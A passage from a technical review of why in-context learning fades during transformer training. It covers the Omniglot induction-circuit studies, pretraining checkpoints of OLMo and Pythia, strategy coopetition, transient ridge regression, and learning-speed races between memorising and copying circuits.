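The probe was trained on familiar words, so it may have failed late in training because it relied on information stored with those words, even if the model still tracked their positions. A second experiment avoids this problem by using the model's own predictions. Anand and colleagues gave checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B a syllogism (all X are Y, all Y are Z, therefore all X are...) and compared the probabilities of Z and Y. With ordinary letters, accuracy rose to almost 100 per cent. When an untrained vector replaced X, accuracy rose early and then fell below 50 per cent, although the logic was the same.

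The L2 remedy did not prevent this loss in their artificial tasks, but erasing the network's table of word vectors every 1,000 steps did. Erasing the table kept the network from relying on information stored there, so the result is good evidence that memorised word information displaces the more general method.

In their version of the Omniglot task, in-context learning persisted for familiar tokens and disappeared only for random ones. They had given a small share of the tokens inconsistent labels, which the model could predict by copying from the context but not from memory. This probably kept copying useful.

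### Was it only the wrong benchmark?

All these losses of ability show up clearly on some test, so one could argue that benchmark curves work well enough and the problem is choosing the wrong benchmark. The in-context test of Singh and colleagues is itself a benchmark, and anyone who had plotted its results would have seen the ability fade.

Researchers can build such a test only if they already know the rival mechanism. Singh and colleagues knew it because they had designed the data to allow exactly two solutions, which nobody does with ordinary text. The Pythia syllogisms look like a fair test of reasoning from context, since the premises are in the prompt, and their curve rises almost to the top. Only someone who already suspected that the model depends on information stored with each word would think of inserting a word that has no such information.

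Even when researchers know both mechanisms, two reasonable tests can disagree. Singh and colleagues also tried a stricter in-context test, which swaps the labels of two characters. As in the diagnostic test for histories A and B, memory then favours the wrong answer, whereas on the standard test it favours neither of the two allowed answers. With $c$ for the contribution of copying and $r$ for that of recall, the two-label model gives

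$$\text{standard accuracy} = \Phi(c), \qquad \text{swapped accuracy} = \Phi(c-r).$$

Suppose copying weakens from 3 to 2.5 while recall grows from 0 to 2.5. Standard accuracy falls only from 99.9 to 99.4 per cent, but swapped accuracy falls from 99.9 to 50. Singh and colleagues saw a similar difference in shorter runs with 12,800 characters, where the swapped score rose above 50 per cent and then fell, while the standard score did not visibly decline.

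The swapped test is more sensitive, but its result is more ambiguous. If copying had stayed at 3 and recall had grown to 3, swapped accuracy would have ended at 50 per cent too, even though copying had not faded. A drop on the swapped test shows that the balance has shifted towards memory. Researchers also need the standard test, or a direct measurement of the circuit, to find out whether copying itself has weakened.

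The objection is right that a better benchmark can solve the problem once someone has identified the competing mechanism. But it offers little help to someone who has only a rising curve and wants to know whether a competing mechanism exists.

### Does in-context learning fade in large language models?

Handwritten characters with fixed labels are very different from ordinary text, and in 2023 Singh and colleagues knew of no documented case of in-context learning fading in a large language model. One possible reason they gave is that language has an enormous number of distinct items and a skewed distribution, both of which delayed the fading in their experiments. A large model might therefore keep in-context learning indefinitely, or nobody might yet have trained one for long enough to lose it. Later studies of pretraining checkpoints give a more complicated answer.

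Basic copying seems to last through training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model, at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. When a label occurred twice in the prompt, both models favoured it at every checkpoint, up to the last at about 4 trillion tokens. At the smaller model's first checkpoint, ablating 16 heads that respond to repeated tokens lowered the repeated label's margin from +0.11 to −1.96, so the copying already depended on those heads.

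In a harder task, every label occurred only once and the model had to find the one paired with the query's class. The larger model learned to do this later, by 630 billion tokens, with a margin of +0.86, and the smaller one never did. The larger model's margin was +0.72 at the end, but with 30 prompts per condition the drop is too small to count as fading.

Models can also get better at more demanding uses of the prompt over training. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that define endings for made-up words. One ending means "big", another "small", a third "one" and a fourth "many". The prompt shows three of the four combinations and asks for the missing one, such as "big many". A model that applies the definitions answers correctly, but one that copies the most similar example gives the ending for "one" instead of the ending for "many".

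Yang and colleagues blocked attention to either the requested value ("many") or the misleading ending in the example to find out which one controlled the answer. Early in the training of OLMo-2-7B, the misleading ending had more influence, but the requested value overtook it between 336 and 630 billion tokens. Four-option accuracy did not rise above chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, so for hundreds of billions of tokens the score did not reflect the change in how the model used its input.

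This is the reverse of the Omniglot result, but it is not universal. Only four of sixteen other series of checkpoints ended clearly above chance. In SmolLM3-3B, the misleading example later regained some influence, and in an older OLMo model, the balance changed direction repeatedly.

Whether in-context learning has faded can also depend on how it is measured. In 12 models, Yin and Steinhardt compared two common measures: accuracy on prompts with worked examples, and the loss-based measure that Olsson and colleagues used. Ablating function vector heads mainly hurt accuracy. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads did more damage to the loss-based measure. Some induction heads also turned into function vector heads, but the reverse never happened, so researchers who tracked only induction heads could mistake a change of mechanism for a loss of the ability.

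In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that large models lose in-context abilities, though the losses they found are temporary. They tested checkpoints of two open model families, OLMo3 and Apertus, on prompts where a superficial pattern competes with the real task. In one test, the answers to a series of addition and subtraction problems run 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the final answer breaks the sequence, so a model that continues the count instead of doing the arithmetic gets it wrong. OLMo3-32B scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion.

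Another of their tests resembles the swapped-label test of Singh and colleagues. Its examples label positive film reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive", so the model has to follow the prompt against what it learned in training. Models again switched back and forth between following the examples and giving the usual labels. With the correct labels restored, scores were stable throughout training, because the examples then agreed with what the model had learned. The training loss was stable too, so a developer watching only the loss and ordinary benchmarks would have had no reason to suspect the switching.

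Wen and colleagues tested several ways that noise might explain the swings. The swings remained when they scored by probability instead of accuracy. One further training step, even a large one, hardly changed the answers, so the model was not close to switching between two behaviours. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. However, a checkpoint that did badly on one dataset often did well on another. For two collections of film reviews, the correlation between scores across checkpoints was only 0.43, so a single bad score doesn't mean that a model has lost in-context learning in general.

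The study measured only answers, and its claim that circuits compete is inferred from them. Still, a drop in performance that reverses within 20 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the training up to that point, looks very different from the long decline in the Omniglot networks. It seems more likely that the circuits survived and the balance between them shifted than that training removed a circuit and formed it again so quickly. Ablations at the low-performing and high-performing checkpoints could settle this.

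The swings matter in practice even if no circuit disappears. Wen and colleagues picked a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did poorly. After the same further training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8 per cent.

So far, large models have shown a lasting loss of in-context learning only for words they were never trained on, as in Pythia. For familiar words, the evidence suggests that copying persists, that some models gain more complex skills late in training, and that models fail temporarily when the prompt conflicts with memory or contains a misleading pattern. The persistence is uncertain because *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* used only five checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model, spread over almost 4 trillion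 tokens. A failure as brief as the one in OLMo3-32B could easily fall between two of them.

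## How the fading circuit shares parts with the one that replaces it

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the induction circuit stays when in-context learning fades from a transformer small enough to examine layer by layer. The circuit's second-layer attention heads go on doing much the same job for the strategy that takes over. By contrast, *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) states that the model will "dismantle the ICL circuit" and put a memory circuit in its place.

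### Four tests for three strategies

The network is much smaller than the 12-layer one in the 2023 study. It has two layers of eight attention heads each, no MLP layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. The images are again Omniglot characters. The researchers flipped and rotated the drawings to get more characters, and trained on 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each. Each input has only two labelled images before the query, one of which always shows the query's character. The labels again stay fixed throughout training.

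Suppose the characters K, M and P have the labels 7, 12 and 30 in training. If the context shows K with 7 and M with 12, and the query is another K, the network could reach the answer 7 in three ways. With in-context learning (ICL), it copies the label beside the K in the context. With in-weights learning (IWL), it recalls from training that K goes with 7. With context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), a hybrid of the two, it uses memory to choose between the labels in the context, 7 and 12, but ignores which character each label is next to.

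All three give the same answer on every training input. Singh and colleagues therefore built a test for each strategy, plus a "Flip" test on which ICL disagrees with the other two:

| Input | Labelled images | Query | ICL answers | CIWL answers | IWL answers | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | K–7, M–12 | K | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| ICL test | K–0, M–1 | K | 0 | a guess | a guess | 0 |
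| IWL test | M–12, P–30 | K | a guess | a guess | 7 | 7 |
| CIWL test | M–7, P–30 | K | a guess | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Flip test | K–12, M–7 | K | 12 | 7 | 7 | 12 |

On most of these tests the researchers compared only the logits of the two labels in the context, so guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. On the IWL test the network again has to choose among all the labels, so guessing is right about 0.008 per cent of the time.

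### A final strategy that is not pure memory

ICL developed first and dominated for a while, with the Flip score above 50 per cent. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network had both ICL and CIWL, and the balance moved steadily towards CIWL. By the end of training, the Flip score was close to 0 and accuracy on the CIWL test was 98.7 per cent.

Accuracy on the IWL test was surprisingly low, reaching only 0.08 per cent, or about one right answer in 1,250, even in a run 16 times as long. Someone with only the ICL and IWL tests would have seen ICL accuracy fall to chance and IWL accuracy barely rise above it, and might have concluded that the network used neither the context nor its memory. Adding the Flip test would not have been enough to identify the mechanism, because CIWL and IWL give the same answer on it. Identifying the hybrid required both a high score on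 the CIWL test and a negligible one on the IWL test.

The network can weakly recall labels without the context. With every attention head removed, only the direct path from the query to the output remains, so the network can't see the context. It still gave the right label a higher logit than the other label 62.5 per cent of the time. Cutting that path but keeping the heads lowered accuracy on the CIWL test slightly, from 98.7 to 96.7 per cent.

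The second-layer heads are mostly responsible for the network's answer. From the query's position, they attend to the label that was paired with the query character in training, wherever that label appears in the context, and copy it to the output. To check the copying, Singh and colleagues left one second-layer head active at a time and manually set its attention to each label. The network's answers followed the attention almost perfectly.

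What the first layer contributes is harder to see. When the researchers blocked its direct effect on the output, accuracy hardly moved (98.7 to 98.5 per cent), so anything it contributes must pass through the second layer. A second-layer head has three inputs that the first layer could affect. These are the query, the keys it compares with the query, and the values, which are the information it copies from each position. Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's contribution to each in turn:

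| First layer's contribution removed from | Accuracy on the CIWL test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| Values | 59.3% |
| Keys | 57.5% |
| Queries | 95.4% |

Since chance is 50 per cent, losing the first layer's contribution to the keys or to the values almost destroys CIWL. Yet a one-layer transformer trained on the same data learned CIWL just as well and, as expected, never developed ICL. The two-layer network had therefore come to depend on a layer that its final strategy could do without. An induction circuit does need a first layer that feeds the keys of the second, so the two strategies may have been using some of the same parts.

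### The first layer changes its job

When in-context learning (ICL) was at its peak, the network used the standard induction circuit, in which previous-token heads in the first layer copied information about each image to the label after it. Later in training, the first-layer heads attended from each label to itself instead of to the image before it.

Singh and colleagues think that these heads then turn each label into something like a typical image of its character, although they could not verify this directly. If they are right, the second layer does the same thing under both strategies: it finds the label whose tag looks most like the query and copies it. The tag comes from the neighbouring image under ICL, and from what the network has memorised about the label under CIWL. For example, in the Flip input K–12, M–7 with K as the query, the 12 carries the trace of K when the tags come from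 the neighbours, so the answer is 12. When the tags come from memory, the 7 carries that trace, so the answer is 7.

The best evidence comes from hybrid networks that the researchers assembled from two checkpoints of the same run. They first combined the second layer and output weights from the end of training, when CIWL dominated, with the first layer from each earlier checkpoint. Apart from a flat stretch at the very beginning, each hybrid scored almost the same as the original network had at the earlier checkpoint. The final second layer performed ICL when it was paired with an early first layer. The researchers then fixed the first layer at one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones. These hybrids still behaved like the network at the checkpoint that supplied the first layer. The move from ICL to CIWL therefore takes place in the first layer.

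The second-layer weights may have changed, but these swaps show that any changes made little difference on these tests. That is more useful for understanding what the layer does than knowing whether its weights changed.

On Flip inputs, the second-layer heads at first attended to the label beside the matching image, as induction heads should, and later attended to the other label. Someone who tracked induction heads by where they attend could easily conclude that they had disappeared, when the main change was in what the first layer passed to them.

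ICL also did not require particular first-layer heads. In the main run it depended on heads 1, 4 and 7, and removing them around the peak reduced performance on the ICL test to chance. But when Singh and colleagues retrained from the same starting weights with those three heads disabled throughout, ICL still appeared, evidently using other heads. It appeared slightly later and then faded a little more slowly.

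### How the later strategy helps the earlier one

It is not obvious why ICL appears first if training ends in CIWL anyway. ICL is not a necessary step toward CIWL. When the researchers blocked ICL by preventing the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, CIWL still developed on nearly the same schedule.

The replacement circuit turned out to help ICL develop, rather than the other way around. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data that only ICL can solve, by shuffling which label went with which character from one input to the next. Training stalled on a long plateau, even though ICL had no rival. In slides for a talk on the work, they put the plateau at a loss of log 2, about 0.69, the loss a network gets by guessing between the two labels in the context.

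An earlier paper from the same group, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), helps explain the stall. It divided the induction circuit into three parts: the first-layer step, matching query to key in the second layer, and copying the label to the output. Improving one part hardly lowers the loss while the others are still poor. When the researchers supplied the first two parts ready-made, copying improved smoothly from the start.

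The 2025 experiment used the same technique. The researchers took the second layer and output weights from the end of the ordinary run, held them fixed, and trained the rest of the network on the ICL-only data. The network now learned quickly, because weights that had been used for CIWL provided most of what ICL required.

Singh and colleagues noted that the ordinary run had passed through a period of ICL, which could have altered its second layer. They therefore trained another network on data that allowed CIWL but not ICL, and borrowed its second layer instead. Second layers from between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into that run helped, but earlier and later ones didn't. A second layer developing towards CIWL can therefore help ICL, but only for a time, probably because it later becomes too specialised.

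The late failures also qualify the claim that the two strategies share a layer. The second layer taken at the end of the ordinary run can support ICL, but the one taken at the end of the CIWL-only run cannot, even though both networks perform CIWL. The most likely explanation is that learning ICL had a lasting effect on the second layer in the ordinary run. If so, how much the two circuits share depends partly on the order in which the network learned them, and two networks with the same final strategy can differ in how easily they could recover the earlier one.

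Timing matters for the same reason. When Singh and colleagues switched checkpoints of the CIWL-only network to the ordinary data, early checkpoints briefly showed ICL, but later ones, with CIWL fully formed, never did. ICL appears only if it can develop faster than CIWL while CIWL is still forming. They call this relationship "coopetition", a term for cooperation between rivals.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* found a similar mixture of cooperation and competition among induction circuits alone. In its three-layer transformer, the circuit in layers 1 and 2 and the circuit in layers 1 and 3 share the previous-token head in layer 1, and they seem to help each other form. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 uses those layers for different functions, and it competes with both of the other circuits. As the researchers varied the starting weights, the dominant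 circuit changed abruptly between competing circuits and gradually between cooperating ones.

### A toy model of the race

To check that sharing and competition are enough to produce a rise and fall, Singh and colleagues reduced the network to four vectors. Vector $a$ represents the first layer's previous-token role, $d$ represents its self-attending role, and $b$ and $c$ represent the shared parts in the second layer. Each has a target, marked with a star. Training lowers the loss

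$$\mathcal{L}=\Bigl(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\Bigr)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2 .$$

The tensor product $a \otimes b \otimes c$ is a three-dimensional array with entries $a_i b_j c_k$. It matches its target only when the combination of all three vectors is right. This is how the model represents a circuit that needs several working parts.

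The expression in large brackets is the error of ICL plus a constant $\mu$, and the factor after it is the error of CIWL. They are multiplied because either strategy can solve the task, so reducing one error makes the other matter less. Even when ICL is perfect, the bracket equals $\mu$ and some loss remains, whereas perfect CIWL brings the whole product to zero. The last term represents competition for the first layer by penalising $a$ and $d$ for being large at the same time, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

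A simplified version makes the handover easier to follow. Suppose $b$ and $c$ have already reached their targets, $a$ is a fraction $x$ of its target, and $d$ is a fraction $y$ of its own. With the targets scaled so that each squared norm is 1, the loss becomes

$$L(x,y)=\bigl((1-x)^2+\mu\bigr)(1-y)^2+\alpha x^2y^2 .$$

The paper's simulation sets $\mu$ and $\alpha$ to 0.1. With neither strategy in place, the loss is 1.1. Full ICL ($x=1$, $y=0$) reduces it to 0.1, but training can lower it further by developing CIWL. Raising $y$ to 0.5 halves the loss to 0.05. Once $y$ is above zero, the competition term starts to push $x$ down. As $y$ approaches 1, the product in the first term shrinks towards zero, so almost nothing keeps $x$ high, and it falls to 0. The loss drops throughout, just as the training loss did while ICL faded.

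If $\mu$ is 0, full ICL already has a loss of 0. Any increase in $y$ would only add to the competition term, so ICL stays.

In the full simulation, $a$, $b$ and $c$ had 20 numbers each and $d$ had 160, because longer vectors take longer to learn and CIWL is the slower strategy. ICL's error stayed on a plateau, dropped sharply and then climbed back as $a$ shrank to zero. Most runs from other random starting points looked the same, though a few stayed on the plateau throughout. With $\mu$ set to 0, ICL became the dominant strategy and remained so.

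Singh and colleagues built the sharing and the competition into this model, so the rise and fall shows only that the two are enough to produce it. An effect they didn't plan is better evidence. In the simulation, the CIWL error rose slightly and briefly when ICL was almost learned. They then checked the real transformer and found a similar small bump in its loss on the CIWL test. They suspect that the growth of ICL briefly pushes CIWL back, but they don't fully understand the bump.

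### Making in-context learning last

The toy model also predicts that ICL should persist if it is learned first and ends up no worse than CIWL, which is the case where $\mu$ is 0. Singh and colleagues suggested that variation in the drawings makes ICL worse in the real network. To use ICL, the network has to recognise that two different drawings show the same character, and the drawing in the context changes from one input to the next, whereas CIWL compares the query with a label, which never changes.

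So they removed that difficulty by making the matching image in the context identical to the query. Each character still had 20 drawings, so the memory task did not change. In the two-layer network, ICL now persisted, and the Flip score settled at 100 per cent instead of falling to 0.

They repeated the test with the larger networks of the 2023 study. With matching images, the Flip score again showed no sign of declining. However, ICL fades much more slowly in these networks and had not completely disappeared even in the comparison run without matching images. The result shows that the intervention works in the predicted direction at a larger scale, but a longer run could still reveal a decline.

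The explanation also fits a 2023 result that was independent of this model. ICL faded faster when each character had more drawings, as it should if variation among the drawings puts ICL at a disadvantage.

*An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) describes a related task in which every Omniglot character had one of two labels and the researchers controlled how often the labels in the context were wrong. When the context labels were always correct, networks still relied strongly on the context at the end of training, even though each character's label stayed fixed and the context did not have to contain the same drawing as the query. This may mean that ICL can persist without identical images, but the runs may also have ended too early for ICL to fade. The networks saw only 6.4 million sequences, and in the main run of Singh and colleagues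 the change of strategy was still in progress at that point. The two studies used different networks and learning rates, so the counts are not strictly comparable.

The results also depend on how the small network is set up. ICL never appeared when the network used either of two other common ways of encoding position. Adding MLP layers left the main result much the same, but with only 5 drawings per character, ICL faded and then came back. This made it hard to be sure which strategy was final, so Singh and colleagues left MLPs out of their main analysis.

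### What remains of the induction circuit

The induction circuit disappeared as an algorithm, because by the end of training the network no longer finds the matching image and copies its neighbour. However, about half of the circuit's components remain in use. The second-layer heads still match and copy, and removing them at the end of training would disable the strategy that replaced induction.

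A falling ICL score doesn't show whether training has erased the circuit completely or left parts of it in use by its replacement, which affects how easily the ability could return. Here, a new first layer was enough to bring ICL back. Shared parts might also explain why OLMo3 could regain lost in-context abilities so quickly.

The task determines which half remains. Gibson and colleagues used Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With an intermediate number of chains to learn, their two-layer network first formed an induction circuit, which works on any chain. With more training, it switched to identifying which memorised chain had produced the sequence.

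In the Markov-chain network, the first layer attended to the previous state under both strategies, because both use information about which states follow which. The second layer changed from attending to the states that had followed earlier matches to spreading its attention over much of the sequence. Tracking only previous-token heads would therefore be misleading in both studies. It would suggest that the Omniglot network had lost the whole circuit, because those heads stop attending to the previous token even though the circuit's second layer still works. It would also suggest that the circuit in the Markov-chain network was intact, because the heads there keep attending to the previous token after the network has stopped using induction.

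## Why a later mechanism displaces an earlier one

An explanation of transience has to cover both why in-context learning forms first and why it does not last. Singh and colleagues attribute its early appearance to cooperation between strategies. Other explanations are based on the complexity of the two solutions, how fast training finds each one, how often each class appears in the data, or the network's initial weights. These explanations lead to different predictions about when a benchmark curve will hide a change of mechanism.

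### A regression task with two known solutions

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, chose in-context linear regression, a task for which both solutions are explicit formulas. Each input is a list of up to 16 pairs $(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \dots$, where $x$ is a vector of eight random numbers and $y = t\cdot x$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2 = 0.125$. The network has to predict a new $y$ from its $x$ and the earlier pairs. The hidden vector $t$, called the task, stays the same within an input and varies between inputs. The researchers drew a fixed set of $M$ tasks once from a normal distribution, and every $t$ used in training comes from this set.

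A network can solve this by ridge regression, which is least squares with a slight pull towards zero:

$$\hat t_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

The rows of $X$ are the earlier $x$ vectors and $Y$ holds their $y$ values. No method has a lower average error when $t$ can be any vector from the normal distribution. But a network that has memorised the $M$ training tasks can do better on those tasks by averaging them, with more weight on the ones that fit the pairs:

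$$\hat t_{\text{mem}} = \frac{\sum_{m} w_m t_m}{\sum_{m} w_m}, \qquad w_m = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - t_m\cdot x_j)^2\Bigr).$$

Suppose $x$ is a single number, so that a task is a slope, and the memorised slopes are 1 and −1. The input so far contains one pair, $x=1$ and $y=0.5$. Ridge regression estimates a slope of $0.5/1.125 = 0.44$. The memorised slopes get weights of $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-9}$, a ratio of about 3,000 to 1, so their weighted average is 0.999. For a new $x$ of 2, ridge regression predicts 0.89 and the weighted average predicts 2.00.

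If the true slope is 1 and noise lowered the first point, the memorising estimate is almost exactly right. If the true slope is 0.5, which is not in the memorised set, the ridge estimate is close and gets closer with every pair, while the memorising estimate stays near 1 no matter how many pairs are added.

On the training tasks, the two estimates converge as the input gets longer, because either method can estimate the slope accurately from enough pairs. Carroll and colleagues found that the third to fifth pairs contributed most to the difference between ridge-like and memorising behaviour. A benchmark that scored only the last prediction in each input could therefore miss a change from one method to the other.

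### Transient ridge

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps. They used values of $M$ from 1 to 32,768, and also trained one network on an unlimited supply of tasks. With 128 tasks or fewer, the trained networks behaved like the memorising estimate. With 362 or more they behaved like ridge, and with 182 or 256 they fell in between.

For $M$ between 16 and 128, the networks approached ridge before they specialised. Their loss on new tasks fell towards the ridge level and then rose to the memorising level. Carroll and colleagues call this "transient ridge". The loss on new tasks reached its minimum at step 2,570 for 16 tasks, 3,180 for 32, 9,200 for 64 and 14,700 for 128. The loss on the training tasks need not rise during this change, because the memorising estimate is more accurate on those tasks.

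The change also affected predictions on familiar tasks. At every checkpoint, the researchers recorded predictions on 512 inputs from a task that all the training sets shared. They used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these predictions varied. The second direction matched the difference between ridge and memorising, although the analysis was given neither formula. As $M$ rose towards the threshold, the networks' paths bent further towards ridge. Random drift can also produce bends in such plots, and the first two directions captured only 27.5 per cent of the variation. The bends are credible mainly because they coincide with the minimum of the loss on new tasks.

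### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Carroll and colleagues explain transient ridge with a result from Bayesian statistics. After $n$ examples, a Bayesian learner favours the solution with the lower value of

$$n\,\ell + \lambda \log n,$$

where $\ell$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ is a measure of its complexity called the local learning coefficient. Memorising has a lower loss but, with enough tasks, a higher complexity than ridge. The first term grows faster than the second, so the learner favours the simple solution at first and the accurate one later. For example, if ridge has a loss 0.01 higher and a coefficient 20 lower, the preference switches at about 19,800 examples. Halving the loss difference moves the switch to about 42,600.

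The coefficient depends on how much the weights can change before the loss gets noticeably worse. In a network with a single weight $w$ whose best value is 0, a loss of $w^2$ stays below 0.0001 only if $w$ is within 0.01 of 0. If the loss is $w^4$, $w$ can be anywhere within 0.1 of 0. The coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4, and the solution with the lower coefficient counts as simpler. A solution in a network with millions of weights can have a low coefficient if most changes to those weights barely affect the loss.

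Carroll and colleagues estimated the coefficient by disturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss increased. The difference in loss between the two methods shrank as $M$ grew, as it should if the explanation is correct. The coefficient of the memorising networks rose with $M$ and passed the ridge level at around the value of $M$ where transient ridge began.

Other measurements are less supportive. The estimated coefficient stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, although memorising more tasks should require more complexity. At some intermediate values of $M$, the coefficient spiked when the loss on new tasks was lowest, which is consistent with a move to a more complex solution. At larger values there was no clear spike, though a general decline in the coefficient across all the networks late in training may have hidden one.

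The formula also predicts that a network should eventually memorise any finite number of tasks, yet networks trained on more tasks than the threshold never moved away from the ridge solution. Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons, including limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility during training. Networks near the threshold reached their lowest loss on new tasks long before training ended, which makes too little training a less likely explanation. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, so capacity may play some part. Gradient descent may also follow the Bayesian rule too loosely for the prediction to hold.

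### Predicting the switch without looking at the weights

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) proposes a similar trade-off but measures complexity without reference to the network. The researchers wrote each strategy out as code and data, compressed it and used the resulting file size. Their approach, rational analysis, comes from cognitive science and asks what an ideal learner would do under given constraints. They treat the network's output as a blend of a memorising and a generalising predictor. The weight on memorising is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, where

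$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\bigr).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is the advantage of memorising in training loss, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the compressed sizes of the memorising and generalising predictors. The researchers fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the outputs of trained networks. Early in training, the complexity term keeps $\eta$ negative and the blend close to the generalising predictor. As $N$ grows, the loss term outweighs the complexity term and the blend shifts toward the memorising predictor.

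The switch comes when the two terms are equal, at

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time to the switch. Measured switching times did grow faster than linearly with the number of training tasks, although the last two departed from the predicted curve.

With only three adjustable numbers, the formula explained 97 per cent of the variation in the networks' predictions for linear regression, on average across network and task settings. It did similarly well when networks had to infer the mix of balls in an urn, and slightly less well on a classification task. However, the researchers modelled only behaviour, and mostly on sequences from the training tasks. A good match with a blend of two predictors does not establish that the network contains two circuits, or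 show what happens to the first one after the switch.

In the same study, widening the MLP layers led to more memorising. In the 2023 Omniglot experiments, by contrast, widening the residual stream made in-context learning last longer. The difference may arise because a wider MLP mainly adds room for memorising.

### Races between subcircuits

Learning speed alone can decide which mechanism forms, even when the network has enough capacity for both. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, trained a network with one attention layer followed by an MLP. Each input listed 100 items labelled +1 or −1, then repeated one of the items without its label. The network memorised the items' labels when the training data contained far fewer than about 10,000 different items, and learned to copy the label from the context when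 the data contained far more.

An MLP trained separately could memorise as many as 50,000 items, which suggests that memory had not run out at 10,000. Nguyen and Reddy therefore looked at learning speed. They modelled the attention head and the MLP as independent parts whose logits add up. Each part learns from the error that the other leaves. As the MLP memorises labels, the remaining error shrinks and the head learns more slowly. If the MLP finishes first, the head never learns to copy.

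Without competition from memory, copying takes a time of roughly

$$t \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0},$$

where $N$ is now the number of items in the context and $\beta_0$ is the initial strength of the head's matching. The time needed to memorise $K$ items grew as about $K^{0.7}$. Setting the two times equal predicts that the threshold number of items should grow as $N^{1.43}$, and the measured exponent was 1.41.

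The formula also explains why the random seed matters. Because $\beta_0$ appears in an exponent, small differences in the starting weights produce large differences in how long copying takes to form. Across about 250 runs near the threshold, copying either formed fairly early or did not form at all, with few cases in between. Averaging these runs into one benchmark curve would give a middling score that hardly any of the networks had.

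Copying can still fade after it has won this race. Once it works, little error remains, so memorising slows down sharply but continues. Suppose training also penalises the strength $w$ of the attention head's output. The loss is then approximately

$$c\,e^{-w} + \tfrac12\lambda w^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty and $c$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the MLP memorises. The best value of $w$ satisfies $w e^{w} = c/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, this gives 5.2 when $c$ is 1, 1.7 when $c$ is 0.01 and 0.09 when $c$ is 0.0001. Memory has removed the benefit of a strong attention head, while the penalty remains. Without a penalty, $w$ keeps growing and copying persists. In the actual transformer, too, fading appeared when the penalty on the attention head was heavier than the one on the MLP.

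This agrees with part of the 2023 Omniglot evidence, where weight decay on the MLP layers reduced the fading but weight decay on the attention layers did not prevent it. It fits less well with the finding that a moderate penalty on all the weights preserved in-context learning. Nguyen and Reddy point out that a general penalty acts on both subcircuits, which makes its effect hard to predict.

### Changing the speed of one competitor

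Gibson and colleagues tested the idea of a race by interfering with it in their Markov-chain networks. The networks' four regimes match those Park and colleagues reported in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024). The network can generalise or memorise, and in each case it can use the frequencies of either single states or neighbouring pairs.

With fewer than about 94 chains, memorisation developed before an induction circuit could form. With more chains, the induction circuit formed first and memorisation later replaced it, up to a second threshold above which the network should never switch. Gibson and colleagues estimated this second threshold at about 7,000 chains by extrapolating from how much longer memorisation took as they added chains. A separate extrapolation from the fraction of chains the network memorised gave about 5,000.

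The team slowed the induction circuit by scaling down the gradient for one of its components, which roughly doubled the lower threshold. In another intervention, they gave the network's second MLP layer the identity of the chain, which made memorising faster, and the threshold rose tenfold. The first result is stronger evidence for a race because the intervention changed only learning speed. It left the losses and complexities of the two solutions unchanged, so an explanation based on those alone doesn't predict the rise. Supplying the chain's identity also makes the memorising solution simpler, so both kinds of explanation predict the tenfold rise.

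The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity instead. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the MLP that produces the predictions lowered the threshold by a factor of ten.

For this task, the training loss can reveal the switch. The researchers could calculate the lowest loss that any generalising strategy can reach, so a network with a lower training loss must have memorised something. The Omniglot task has no comparable threshold because copying alone can solve it.

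Memory does not always come second. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a two-layer network in which it forms first, because a single direction in the weights is enough to link each common token to its usual partner. The researchers proved that, once this memory is strong and the vocabulary is large, the gradient for the induction circuit shrinks to a fraction

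$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

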